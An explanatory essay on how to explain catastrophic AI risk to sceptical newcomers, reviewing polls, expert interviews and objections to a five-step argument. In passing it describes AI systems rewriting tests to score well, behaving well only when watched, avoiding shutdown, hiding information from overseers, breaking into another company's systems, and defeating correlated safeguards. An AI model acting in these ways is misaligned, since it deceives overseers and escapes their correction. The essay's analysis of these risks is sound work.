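# Explaining AI Risk to Sceptical Newcomers

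## Who are the sceptical newcomers, and what are they asked to believe?

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control or harm on a comparable scale. Some AI researchers and company heads think this is likely enough to warn the public about. Others who know the technology just as well think the fear is misplaced. Most people are in neither group. They have come across the idea in a headline, a film or a conversation, and have at most a first impression of it.

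A sceptical newcomer is someone who has heard little of the case for catastrophic AI risk and starts out thinking it unlikely or unimportant. This scepticism is understandable, because experts dispute the claim, it partly concerns machines that do not exist yet, and people have predicted the end of the world many times before. In statistics, a prior is the probability a person gives a claim before hearing a new argument or piece of evidence. A newcomer who starts with a low prior may turn out to be right. People in the AI debate also use the half-joking term p(doom) for a person's probability that AI causes extinction or a similar catastrophe.

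### The argument in five steps

Writers divide the case for catastrophic AI risk into different steps. The version below has five, and a listener can accept or reject each one separately.

1. Developers build very capable systems. "Very capable" means able to do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, and to plan and act through computers over weeks or months as well as answer questions. The argument works without a date, so long as somebody gets there eventually.

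2. The systems' goals are not reliably the intended ones. Nobody sets the goal of a modern AI system the way one sets a thermostat. Developers choose a score, and a training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers until it scores well. The score may miss the point: a programming system that earns points whenever its code passes the tests can earn them by rewriting the tests. Or the score may be fine, and the system picks up a habit that matched it during training and departs from it elsewhere. Researchers use the name alignment for the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers and users intend. A "goal" in this sense is only the outcome that a system's behaviour steers towards, with no feelings or wishes implied.

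3. Capable systems have reasons to keep control. Whatever outcome a system steers towards, it will usually get further if it keeps running, has money and computing power, and keeps its goal as it is. One system runs a shipping network and another proves theorems; switching them off stops both. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals tend to seek the same means, such as resources and staying switched on. Malice plays no part in it. The claim is much weaker for a system that does one short task and stops, since such a system gains little by outlasting the task.

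4. Correction fails. Engineers find faults in new technology all the time and fix them, so anyone who makes this argument has to explain why they would not do so again. The system might recognise a test and behave well until the test is over. It might act faster than people can check. Or the people in charge might see the fault and still hesitate, because they depend on the system or fear that a rival will overtake them.

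5. The harm is very large. A system that nobody can correct is not yet a catastrophe. It also needs reach, through networks, money, factories, weapons or the people it persuades, before it could take decisions out of human hands for good or kill on a vast scale. Permanent loss of human control counts even if nobody dies.

Because each step rests on the ones before it, a person's probability for the whole chain is a product:

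P(all five) = P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × P(4, given 1 to 3) × P(5, given 1 to 4)

Someone who gives every factor 80% arrives at about 33%, while someone who gives every factor 50% arrives at about 3%. These inputs are invented, but they show how two people who both call each step "plausible" can reach estimates that differ by a factor of ten. To learn why, they have to find the crux, the disputed point that would change a person's mind if it were settled.

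The "given" in each factor is easy to forget. Judging step 4 means picturing a world in which very capable systems already have the wrong goals and reasons to resist, and asking how correction would go there, which is harder than fixing today's chatbots. The product also covers only this one route. People could use AI to do catastrophic harm on purpose, and someone who rejects step 3 outright can still worry about that.

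Early survey evidence suggests that most of the public accepts something close to step 1. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023), a poll for the think tank Rethink Priorities, estimated that 67% of US adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would ultimately become more intelligent than people. Only 22% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years. At least 45% of adults (67% minus 22%) therefore accepted something close to step 1 without expecting extinction on that timescale. Some of them may have expected it later, or feared a loss of control that people survive. The rest presumably doubted one of the later steps, or had never heard them.

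### Unfamiliar or unconvinced

Advocates often lose sight of the important difference between not understanding AI risk and disagreeing about it. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson describes many conversations about AI risk with friends and family. His overall impression was that they were sceptical because they didn't understand the risks, rather than because they really disagreed.

Some of what he heard fits that description. People asked him why AI would turn malicious when it is just a machine without desires. That objection is to a claim the five steps don't make, and Wilson found that briefly explaining literal-minded goals and instrumental convergence often helped. But people also told him that every new technology brings predictions of catastrophe that don't come true. A person can understand all five steps and still think that, so explaining them again doesn't answer the objection.

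Familiarity and conviction are separate questions, which gives four combinations. The people in the table are invented.

| | Unconvinced | Convinced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Has heard little of the argument** | A nurse who uses a chatbot to draft letters, once saw a headline about extinction and took it for science fiction | A student who has seen the films and some alarming clips, and expects AI to wipe people out, but could not say how |
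| **Knows the argument** | A software engineer who can recite all five steps and thinks step 4 is wrong, because companies will switch off a product that misbehaves | A civil servant who has read both sides and thinks the chance of catastrophe high enough to plan for |

Only the nurse is a sceptical newcomer. She and the engineer might give a pollster the same answer, but they need different conversations because he has already heard the reasons that are new to her, and he has a reason of his own for disagreeing, which may be a good one. The student is easy to overlook because she already agrees and would give a pollster the same answer as the civil servant, even though nobody has ever put the argument to her.

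Pollsters have measured how much people hear about AI, but people can hear a lot about AI without knowing the argument that it is dangerous. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,320 US adults in June and July 2026 how much they had heard, read or seen about AI. Someone who had heard only about students using it to cheat on homework could answer "a great deal". A Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,277 US adults, which ended on 20 September 2026, asked about something closer to the argument. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 69% had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. That is a large audience for the warning, but it is unclear how many of them could reconstruct step 3.

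### Four things that "concern" can mean

Survey writers use "concern" to mean at least four different things: the probability a person states, how much they worry in everyday life, whether they agree that the risk should be a priority, and how willing they are to do something about it. Readers then take a figure for one of these as evidence for another.

The Rethink Priorities survey is a useful historical illustration because Elsey and Moss deliberately measured probability and worry separately. They polled 2,444 US adults online on 14 April 2023 and weighted the answers to represent the population. They estimated that 9% thought extinction from AI at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50. They also asked how much people worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI on themselves and on society, and estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all.

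Wilson finds the pairing striking and argues that if 22% think extinction moderately likely, at least 22% ought to worry a lot. That does not follow, because people can think a disaster moderately likely without worrying about it much. Many people who live on a fault line expect a big earthquake in their lifetime with about that likelihood and rarely think about it. The worry question was also broader, covering jobs, privacy and anything else a respondent disliked about AI. The two percentages do not show that the people who worried were the people who expected extinction.

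The probabilities people give also depend on how the question is asked. YouGov, a polling firm, had recently asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction, with no time limit. Elsey and Moss report that 17% answered "very likely" and another 27% "somewhat likely". The total, 44%, is twice the 50-year figure. The missing deadline probably explains only part of the gap, because the samples and answer scales also differed. Elsey and Moss caution that on a subject this new to most respondents, some answers may be pseudo-opinions, made up on the spot because a pollster asked.

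People who worry about AI are often worried about something other than catastrophe. Chapman University in California surveys what Americans fear, and AI entered its top ten for the first time in data from spring 2026. According to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026), AI harming the political process ranked third and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh. Someone can worry a great deal about both and still not believe that AI could cause human extinction.

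How much priority people give AI risk depends heavily on whether the question makes them choose between concerns. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Elsey and Moss put it to 2,503 US respondents on 2 and 3 June that year, and 59% agreed while 26% disagreed. Moss and Sleegers (2023) started from these figures in their study of the dissenters, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*. Respondents could agree with the statement without ranking AI risk above any other concern, because it allows for any number of global priorities.

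Asking voters to rank issues is a stricter test of concern. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered US voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, and 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. That leaves only about 2% who did both, allowing for rounding, so most of the voters who ranked AI highly did not think extinction likely. The title's "don't care" overstates the result, because voters who put rent or a parent's hospital bills first may still care about AI.

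Willingness to act is the least well measured of the four. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) notes that around 60% of people in various polls say they are concerned about losing control of AI, but no mass public mobilisation has followed. In the paper's own fieldwork, with about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. The paper also reports that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low. This evidence is indirect, and it comes from people who want to mobilise the public and are explaining why that has not happened. To measure willingness directly, researchers would need to ask people whether they would write to a representative, give money or change their vote, and then check whether they did.

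Support for regulation is a poor measure of whether people believe in AI risk. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86% of US adults backed making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, but respondents only had to agree to a requirement that would fall on the companies.

### How many people are unconcerned?

The same Quinnipiac poll, released on 30 September 2026, gives the clearest recent count of people who are not concerned about extinction. Quinnipiac asked US adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" A quarter were unconcerned: 14% answered "not so concerned" and 11% "not concerned at all". Another 35% were somewhat concerned and 38% very concerned. Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity* gives the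 sample as 1,202 adults, polled from 24 to 27 September, with a margin of error of 3.5 points. With that margin, the unconcerned make up about 21% to 29% of US adults.

Quinnipiac's method is better than most. It calls randomly generated phone numbers, and Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, counts it among the pollsters that draw probability samples. He leaves out panels that anyone can sign up to, because their results can be misleading. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when the Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%. When the group of interest is a minority, careless or joking answers can outnumber the real ones.

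The question's wording is the weak point, because a respondent could take "concerned" to mean how probable the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Elsey and Moss had already made this criticism of a similar YouGov question in 2023. A person who puts the chance at one in a thousand might reasonably answer "very concerned", given what is at stake. Even Roser, who is careful about wording, treats the 73% who are concerned as 73% who believe there is a risk. People can also be concerned about survival without accepting the five steps. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

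Pollsters who asked more directly about likelihood got more divided answers. Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 US adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The remaining 37% gave other answers, and may have included people who were unsure as well as people who saw little danger. The Pulse of NH's *Most americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that a third of Americans saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI in an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll of 9 to 13 October. The other two thirds are not necessarily all sceptics, since some may see a medium risk.

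From 3 to 6 November 2026, the Russian outlet Naked Science and the pollster Russian Field asked 1,800 Russian adults online whether fears of AI slipping out of human control were justified or exaggerated. Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* reports that 31% chose one of the two "exaggerated" answers. It puts the "justified" share at over 60%, but the two figures it gives for that share, 18% and 41%, add up to 59%. The question was about loss of control, and a person can think that likely without expecting it to kill anyone.

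Roughly one American adult in four was unconcerned about AI as a threat to survival in the autumn of 2026. The number of sceptical newcomers could be smaller, because some of the unconcerned, like the engineer, know the argument and reject it. It could also be larger, because some people who have never heard the argument and think extinction very unlikely still told Quinnipiac they were "somewhat concerned", since extinction would be terrible. To count the newcomers, a pollster would have to ask the same people how likely they think extinction is and have them explain in their own words why anyone thinks AI could be so dangerous.

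## What are their objections?

The fullest records of sceptics' objections come from people who are not newcomers. Two researchers questioned AI specialists, and a third interviewed members of a movement that discusses AI risk all the time. Both groups had room to explain their reasoning, so it is easier to examine than that of newcomers, whose objections mostly appear in survey answers a sentence or two long.

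### Conversations with 97 researchers

In February and March 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers and later published the results as *Interviews*. Gates picked 92 at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences in 2021, and found the other five through recommendations.

Gates first asked whether AI would ever be able to do all the jobs people do now, including a chief executive's. At some point in the conversation, 73 of the 97 said it would. Gates then put two arguments to them, both involving an imaginary AI chief executive.

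The alignment argument corresponds to step 2. Someone tells the AI chief executive to make as much profit as possible without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Engineers find it hard to turn wishes like these into mathematics that a system can optimise. A highly intelligent system will therefore not pursue exactly what its designers intended, which is dangerous.

The shutdown argument is the instrumental convergence argument from step 3. The AI chief executive's plans keep failing because people switch it off, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown. If it needs approval from humans who only want a one-page memo, it can leave things out.

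The researchers split on both arguments. For the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point, 40 never did and two gave no answer. For the shutdown argument, the figures were 55, 36 and six. These counts overstate support for the arguments, because the analysts counted anyone who ever said "valid" under "valid", even if they also said "invalid". At some point, 58 people called the alignment argument invalid. Only 95 answered, so at least 18 must have said both (55 + 58 − 95). Some presumably changed their minds as they talked. Others may have accepted that a system would miss its target but denied that this was dangerous.

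The most common reason for rejecting the alignment argument was that developers would solve such problems in the normal course of building AI, although the analysts warn that this category includes very mixed remarks. Some researchers said that people have alignment problems too, and that society copes with them. Others expected testing to catch faults before release, thought nobody would write such a bad objective, or doubted that alignment had to be perfect. Researchers who rejected the shutdown argument mostly said that developers would not set the objective that way, or that people or other AI systems would be keeping watch. Seventeen researchers worried more about people misusing AI.

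Five to six months later the team emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of those, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new at work. The team did not ask what the effect was. Among people who had accepted the alignment argument, 45% reported an effect, compared with about 60% of people who had never accepted it, some of whom may have come away with better-formed doubts.

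The analysts admit several biases. Gates tended to skip later questions when an interviewee rejected the arguments or seemed frustrated. For example, 24 of 58 people said they had changed their mind about something during the interview, but Gates had avoided asking those who seemed very unlikely to have done so. One person sorted most of the remarks into categories without blinding, and nobody checked all of them. Respondents may also have shifted their answers towards what they guessed Gates hoped to hear (a demand effect), since Gates asked many of them whether they would work on alignment.

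### Sceptics inside effective altruism

Effective altruists try to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of them rank AI risk among the most important causes. For *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, Trötzmüller (2022) interviewed 22 who disagreed. He advertised on Reddit, Slack and Facebook for people who thought AI safety got too much attention, and selected only those who doubted that AI could plausibly cause extinction or who thought the movement overrated the problem.

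Trötzmüller did not count how often each argument came up, and a long list of remarks under one heading might come from a single person. The interviews therefore show which objections exist, but not how common they are. The interviewees were also more like people who know the argument for AI risk well than people who have barely heard of it. About 40% had spent at least 100 hours reading, thinking or talking about AI safety. Trötzmüller started out believing the risk was substantial, found only a few of the interviewees' objections convincing, and did not meaningfully change his position.

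### Field's survey of 111 experts

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, turned objections like these into statements that people could rate. He took 42 transcripts of Gates's interviews, used a language model to extract the main objections, and reworded nine of them. He then emailed 1,090 people with a background in machine learning, mostly people who had written conference papers, and 111 (about 10%) responded.

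The table gives seven of the nine statements. "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The last three columns show average ratings, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Step | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
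| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1 | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 1 | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3 | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3 | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 4 | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
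| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | All | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | All | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

None of the specific objections won a majority. The last two rows show that at least one expert in five thought both that people overstate the catastrophic risks and that researchers should be concerned about them. These views are compatible, so agreement with a mild statement such as the last one is weak evidence of what a person thinks of the argument.

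Field sees two worldviews in the answers. In the "controllable tool" view, AI will have no goals of its own, people can always turn it off, and talk of catastrophe is overstated. In the "uncontrollable agent" view, AI will develop self-preservation drives and researchers should worry. The statements within each view tend to go together, but Field linked two statements whenever their correlation reached 0.25, which is fairly weak. An expert who accepts half of a worldview and rejects the other half would not be unusual in this data.

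Field also ran a small experiment in which he randomly assigned each respondent one of four short readings, then asked for the ratings again. One was by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher and textbook author, on why alignment is hard. The others were Bill Joy's older warning about technology in general, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid scenario of the near future, and, as the control, a *Wired* news article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Concern rose slightly after the readings, but no shift was statistically significant. Respondents found Russell's reading the most convincing, which fits Gates's finding that machine-learning researchers prefer technical material written by their peers.

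The experiment was too small to support Field's suggestion that the experts resisted because their worldviews are robust. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, or about 22 for each reading. With groups that small, the survey could reliably detect a passage's effect only if it moved readers roughly three quarters of a point further than the control did, and few texts that take under five minutes to read could move a specialist that far.

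### Does scepticism come from not knowing the argument?

Field proposes that experts may be sceptical more because they are unfamiliar with alignment research than because they disagree with it. Wilson reached a similar view after talking to friends and family. If they are right, better explanations would remove most of the scepticism, so the claim is worth testing carefully.

The gap in knowledge is real, but smaller than Field's abstract suggests. In his results, 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, another 16% knew a little about it, and some of the remaining 63% had at least heard the name. In the abstract, he writes that only 21% had heard of it.

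The link between that gap and scepticism is weak. People who were more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in agreement. Field also reports that 29% of the people who knew the concept thought future AIs would be tools without goals, compared with 41% of the rest. Since about 23 people knew the concept, that difference amounts to about three people.

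The sample also includes safety researchers, who know the vocabulary from their work and mostly chose that work because they were worried. There were very few of them, probably seven, since all nine of their average ratings are exact sevenths. But even seven people at the extreme end of both scales can create a correlation. If they rated their familiarity two points higher than everyone else did, they alone would produce a correlation of about −0.16, assuming a typical spread of answers. The academics and engineers would then account for little of the reported correlation, and Field does not report the figure without the safety researchers.

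Causation could also run the other way, since people who find the idea of AI catastrophe frightening have more reason to read about it than people who find it silly. People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Half of Field's experts agreed that self-preservation drives would emerge in advanced AI, including many who did not know the term "instrumental convergence", which covers such drives.

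The other interviews count against a strong version of the claim. In Gates's sample, 30 people who had never heard of AI alignment called the alignment argument valid once they heard it. They made up a little over half of those new to the term, compared with around 60% of those who already knew it. Trötzmüller's most experienced sceptics were unusual, and he had chosen them for their doubts, but they had spent over 100 hours on the subject and had clearly remained sceptical after hearing an explanation.

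Another possible reason for the lack of concern is an assumption that *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* describes among machine-learning researchers: things go well by default, so nobody needs to change course until the evidence to the contrary is overwhelming. Someone who assumes this can learn every concept in the alignment literature and remain unconcerned, because the disagreement is about who has the burden of proof. Unfamiliarity probably explains some scepticism, and explaining the concepts will persuade some people, but the data do not support the idea that unfamiliarity explains most scepticism.

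### Step 1: AI like that is a long way off

Most of the objections are to one of the five steps in the case for catastrophic risk. People object to step 1 by saying that very capable AI is far away or will never come. A translator in Trötzmüller's interviews had heard for decades that machines would take over translation, but still spent working days fixing the machines' errors.

A more careful objector argued that current systems learn statistical patterns, but general intelligence may need something more. Nobody knows what the missing ingredient is, though evolution may have supplied it by leaving organisms to survive in a world they did not control. Progress in pattern-learning therefore does not show how close we are to finding it. On this view, someone who worried about AI in 2022 had no better grounds than someone who worried in the 1990s, when the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry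 Kasparov.

People who take the risk seriously answer that if alignment takes decades to solve, work on it should start early even if the deadline is distant. They also doubt that the ingredient has to exist, because pattern-learning keeps doing things people thought it could not. Another sceptical interviewee admitted being surprised by how much it had already done.

AI progress in 2025 and 2026 has damaged this objection more than any other. In 2022 one interviewee said that a computer would never come up with a reasonable forecast of when AGI might arrive, because the question spans too many fields. Current systems routinely handle questions like that and can work on programming tasks for hours, so "not for a very long time" is much harder to defend than it was. The careful version, that AI still lacks an ingredient nobody has identified, is harder to refute because no run of good results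 can rule it out. A sceptic can still say that tasks with a clear measure of success are a poor guide to the open-ended work that step 1 describes.

### Step 2: developers will get the goals right

Developers have strong commercial reasons to make AI do what customers want, because otherwise it will not sell. When they find a fault, they retrain the system and try again. AI also learns from human writing, so it may pick up human morality. Even if it does not share every human value exactly, it could still be useful and safe.

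The optimists can add that AI will help with alignment. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes a scenario in which developers run 10,000 emulations of the most competent and trustworthy researchers at ten times human speed. That would provide 100,000 researcher-years of alignment work every year. People would only have to align systems about as capable as themselves, and those systems would then work on aligning more capable ones.

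Retraining removes only the faults people notice. A system that behaves well whenever someone checks looks the same as a system with the right goals, and both can succeed in the market. Using AIs as researchers does not solve this problem, because people must know that the first of them are trustworthy before relying on work that is too fast or too advanced for people to check. For many informed people, the main question is whether those first AI researchers will be good enough.

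Another objection at this step is that the argument contradicts itself. According to *Why They Disagree* (2025), one of the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's premises is that people imagine an AI clever enough to destroy the world but limited enough to be derailed by a bug or blind rule-following. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees similarly argued that an AI intelligent enough to prevent its own shutdown would surely know that it had overstepped its instructions.

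An AI probably would know what we meant. But a fraudster understands exactly what a client wants and does something else with the money, and an AI could likewise understand a wish without acting on it. This answer is sound, but anyone who gives it has to drop the popular story in which a factory AI takes an order for paperclips too literally and turns everything into paperclips. A sceptic who has heard only that story is right to find it odd.

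Recent progress has made the objection stronger as a description of everyday products but weaker as a prediction about future systems. Chatbots usually grasp what people mean, including what they leave unsaid, which would have surprised many who expected literal-minded machines. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as a document for staff at the AI company Anthropic, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned", but still holds that alignment is hard and unsolved. Both can be true if the hard part is aligning systems whose work people can no longer check. Optimists also have to account for agents such as OpenAI's, which broke into another company's systems during a test in July 2026.

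### Step 3: tools have no goals

Wilson's friends and family meant that a machine has no desires. A machine-learning specialist, like those in Field's survey, can mean something more precise.

One of Trötzmüller's interviewees argued that designers could keep a system from learning to avoid being switched off. A system learns what its training rewards, so it would learn to avoid shutdown if designers gave a low score to any training run in which somebody switched it off. If they threw those runs away instead, shutdown would never affect the score, and the system would have no way to learn that being off is bad.

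This objection is a good point about systems that only repeat what training rewarded, but it is weaker against systems that plan. A traveller whose ticket is on their phone can work out that the phone needs charging without ever having been punished for a flat battery. A system that can work out what its task requires may work out in the same way that it needs to keep running. Specialists disagree about whether present training methods produce planning this general, and about whether such planning stays within one task.

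Another version of this objection is that companies could choose to keep AI as a tool. The same group of interviewees expected this. One could not see why anyone would let an AI both devise a solution and carry it out, and another asked why anyone would give an AI access to its own code. That prediction has failed. Companies now sell agents that write and run software, and developers use such agents to help build new models, because an agent that needs no supervision saves more time.

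The objection about goals has held up better. Today's agents mostly work on their current task. An agent that breaks a rule to finish a task has shown that it will work around an obstacle, but not that it seeks money or control in everything it does. Evidence of short-lived goals has grown a great deal, much more than evidence of lasting ones.

### Step 4: someone will switch it off

The first objection people raise in conversation is that we could just switch the AI off, which sounds naive when described as pressing a single button. Only 35% of the experts in Field's survey agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, but the word "always" made the statement easy to reject.

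A serious sceptic points to the many safeguards against an AI takeover. Companies test a system before release. Several people supervise it, so bribing or fooling one of them is not enough. Taking over anything large would require money and time, and the system would have to get both without arousing suspicion among organisations with far greater resources. It would have to get past every one of these checks, since any one of them could stop it.

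The sums favour this argument if the checks are independent. Three safeguards that each catch nine dangerous faults in ten will together miss one in a thousand:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

But these safeguards may not be independent. A system that behaves well only while people are watching would defeat the test, the supervisor and the auditor in the same way, and the chance that all three miss the problem could then be closer to one in ten. And because software can be copied, an off switch only reaches the copies people know about.

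This objection is about as strong as it was in 2022, though both sides now have better examples. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI contained its agents, but only about a week after the attack had ended. A sceptic can say that correction worked, while someone worried about AI can say that it came after the damage and might be too slow against a more capable system.

### Step 5: intelligence is not power

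Some sceptics accept that a very capable AI might have the wrong goals and escape control, but doubt that it could do much. Some argue that events depend on so many unpredictable things that extra intelligence soon stops helping, just as a better weather model still fails a few weeks ahead. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees said that an AI without a body cannot smash a desk. Another argued that human power comes from millions of people organising themselves rather than from individual brains, which have hardly changed in 10,000 years, and that one machine would be facing all of those people.

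The weakest part of this argument is its comparison with one machine. Developers can run many copies of a model at once, and the copies can divide up work. Optimists want to put 10,000 such copies to work as fast alignment researchers, but there would be just as many of them if their goals were wrong. Unpredictability affects everyone, so an AI would only need to plan better than the people opposing it. An AI without a body could pay people to act for it, deceive them, or wait until they put it in charge of more equipment.

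None of this shows that a takeover would succeed. Agents can now break into computer systems, which weakens the doubt about their digital reach. The doubt about their physical reach is almost unchanged, because there is almost no evidence either way. An informed sceptic may have the most room to disagree at this step. But losing control permanently requires less physical power than killing everyone does, so someone who finds extinction far-fetched still needs a reason to doubt a permanent loss of control.

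### There is no evidence

Several objections apply to all five steps at once. Andreessen objects that the claim is unfalsifiable. As *Why They Disagree* reconstructs his argument, claims without testable hypotheses are closer to religion than to science, and extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. A respondent in Field's survey complained that one reading had "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Others objected to forecasts that extend a line on a graph, since trends often flatten.

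Nobody can test the whole argument in advance, but researchers can test several parts of it. They can check whether systems exploit badly chosen scores, behave differently when they detect a test, or interfere with attempts to stop them. Each of these tests could produce evidence against the argument. The last step is difficult to test because the only direct test would be the catastrophe itself. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees would believe that a rogue AI was as dangerous as a nuclear arsenal only after seeing an AI destroy a city. Governments do not apply that standard to other disasters, but the interviewee is right that all evidence before that point is indirect.

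Another interviewee made a more modest request in 2022, for fewer big arguments and more examples of AI that had already gone wrong. People who explain the risk can now give such examples. The objection that there is no evidence is therefore much weaker, though sceptics are still correct to say that there is no evidence of anything near that scale.

Some sceptics also distrust the source. Trötzmüller's interviewees noticed that much of the argument comes from a few writers, that it flatters people who work in technology, and that researchers gain money and status if their own problem is the most important one in history. A motive does not make a claim false, and readers can check the five steps without trusting the writers. But people who have no time to check can reasonably ask who benefits.

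*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found plenty of criticism in newspapers and opinion pieces but hardly any academic work that developed a systematic case. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, have since reviewed the tacit assumptions behind claims of existential risk from AI. A newcomer who looks for the best case against the argument will therefore find it less clearly laid out than the case for it. This difference reflects who has written on the subject and is little evidence of who is right.

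### What members of the public say

The public's most common objection attacks none of the steps. For their study of people who disagree with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, Moss and Sleegers asked 1,101 US adults from an online panel what they thought of it and why. The 342 who disagreed gave these reasons, and some gave more than one:

| Reason | Share of those who disagreed |
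| --- | --- |
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| It is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control it | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% |
| It is science fiction | 2.9% |
| AI has no physical body | 0.6% |

The statement compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which probably prompted people to talk about priorities. The figures are also unweighted and cover only those who disagreed. Still, they differ strikingly from the interviews. Only two people in the whole group mentioned that AI has no body, and very few called the idea science fiction, although people who explain AI risk often prepare for both objections.

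"Other priorities" was more common among younger people, at 43% of those below the median age against 28% of the rest, and many of the answers mentioned climate change. Moss and Sleegers had not planned that comparison, so it needs confirming. Trötzmüller's effective altruists made a more developed version of the same objection. They said that money is limited, and that a donor can be fairly sure of saving children's lives with it today, whereas nobody can show that a given alignment project reduces the risk at all. Replying that extinction would be worse than anything else does not help much, because the donor also needs reasons to think that its probability is not tiny and that the work would lower it. AI progress has made it easier to argue that the probability is not tiny, but has done little to show that the work would lower it.

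People who answered "not yet" often treated it as a complete argument, reasoning that AI cannot cause extinction now, so nobody has to worry now. They may have been assuming there will be time to react later. That assumption belongs to step 4, and someone explaining the risk could ask about it directly. Some answers about control rested on a plain mistake, such as the belief that an AI can only do what it was programmed to do. An explanation is most likely to help with these answers, but they made up under a tenth of the total.

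AI researchers also mostly name nearer problems when they answer in their own words. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a survey in which University College London asked them, "What worries you most about AI?" Of 3,718 answers, 3.4% mentioned existential risk and 4.0% mentioned alignment and control. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%). Karanam fairly concludes that most researchers are not preoccupied with apocalyptic scenarios. But the survey doesn't show that they think the risk is negligible, because they were asked only about their greatest worry.

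The reasons people give may also not be their real ones. Moss and Sleegers warn that people can make up a reason afterwards for an attitude they already had, or have several reasons at once, so someone who gets a good answer to their objection may still disagree just as much.

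## Does hearing the argument change their minds?

Most people who read one argument for catastrophic AI risk, or hear one talk about it, don't change their estimate of its probability. Those who do usually raise it. The average rise in the studies below ranges from about one to eleven percentage points, probably partly because the researchers asked in different ways. The averages also include many people who were already worried, so they are a poor guide to how sceptical newcomers react.

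### A short argument on a screen

In 2024 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* calls the exercise "small and scrappy", but it is one of the more informative tests because it had a control.

Respondents first estimated the probability that very advanced AI, if humanity developed it, would cause extinction or leave humanity "substantially disempowered". They then read one of eleven short texts, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again. Ten of the texts were arguments for AI risk. The eleventh was also introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

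The starting answers were high, with a mean of 24% and a median of 11%. One commenter doubted that people really believed this, since the world would look quite different if the typical person expected a one-in-nine chance of extinction. Some respondents may also have taken "substantially disempowered" to mean something much milder than extinction.

In the main round, 65% of respondents gave the same probability twice, 20% went up and 15% went down. Out of 500 people, that is roughly 100 who went up and 75 who went down. If everyone who changed their answer had flipped a coin to decide the direction, a gap at least that wide would still turn up about 6% of the time. The mean across the ten real arguments rose by about 1.3 points. The main round is therefore only weak evidence that the arguments raised people's estimates at all, and better evidence that a short text doesn't move the average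 far.

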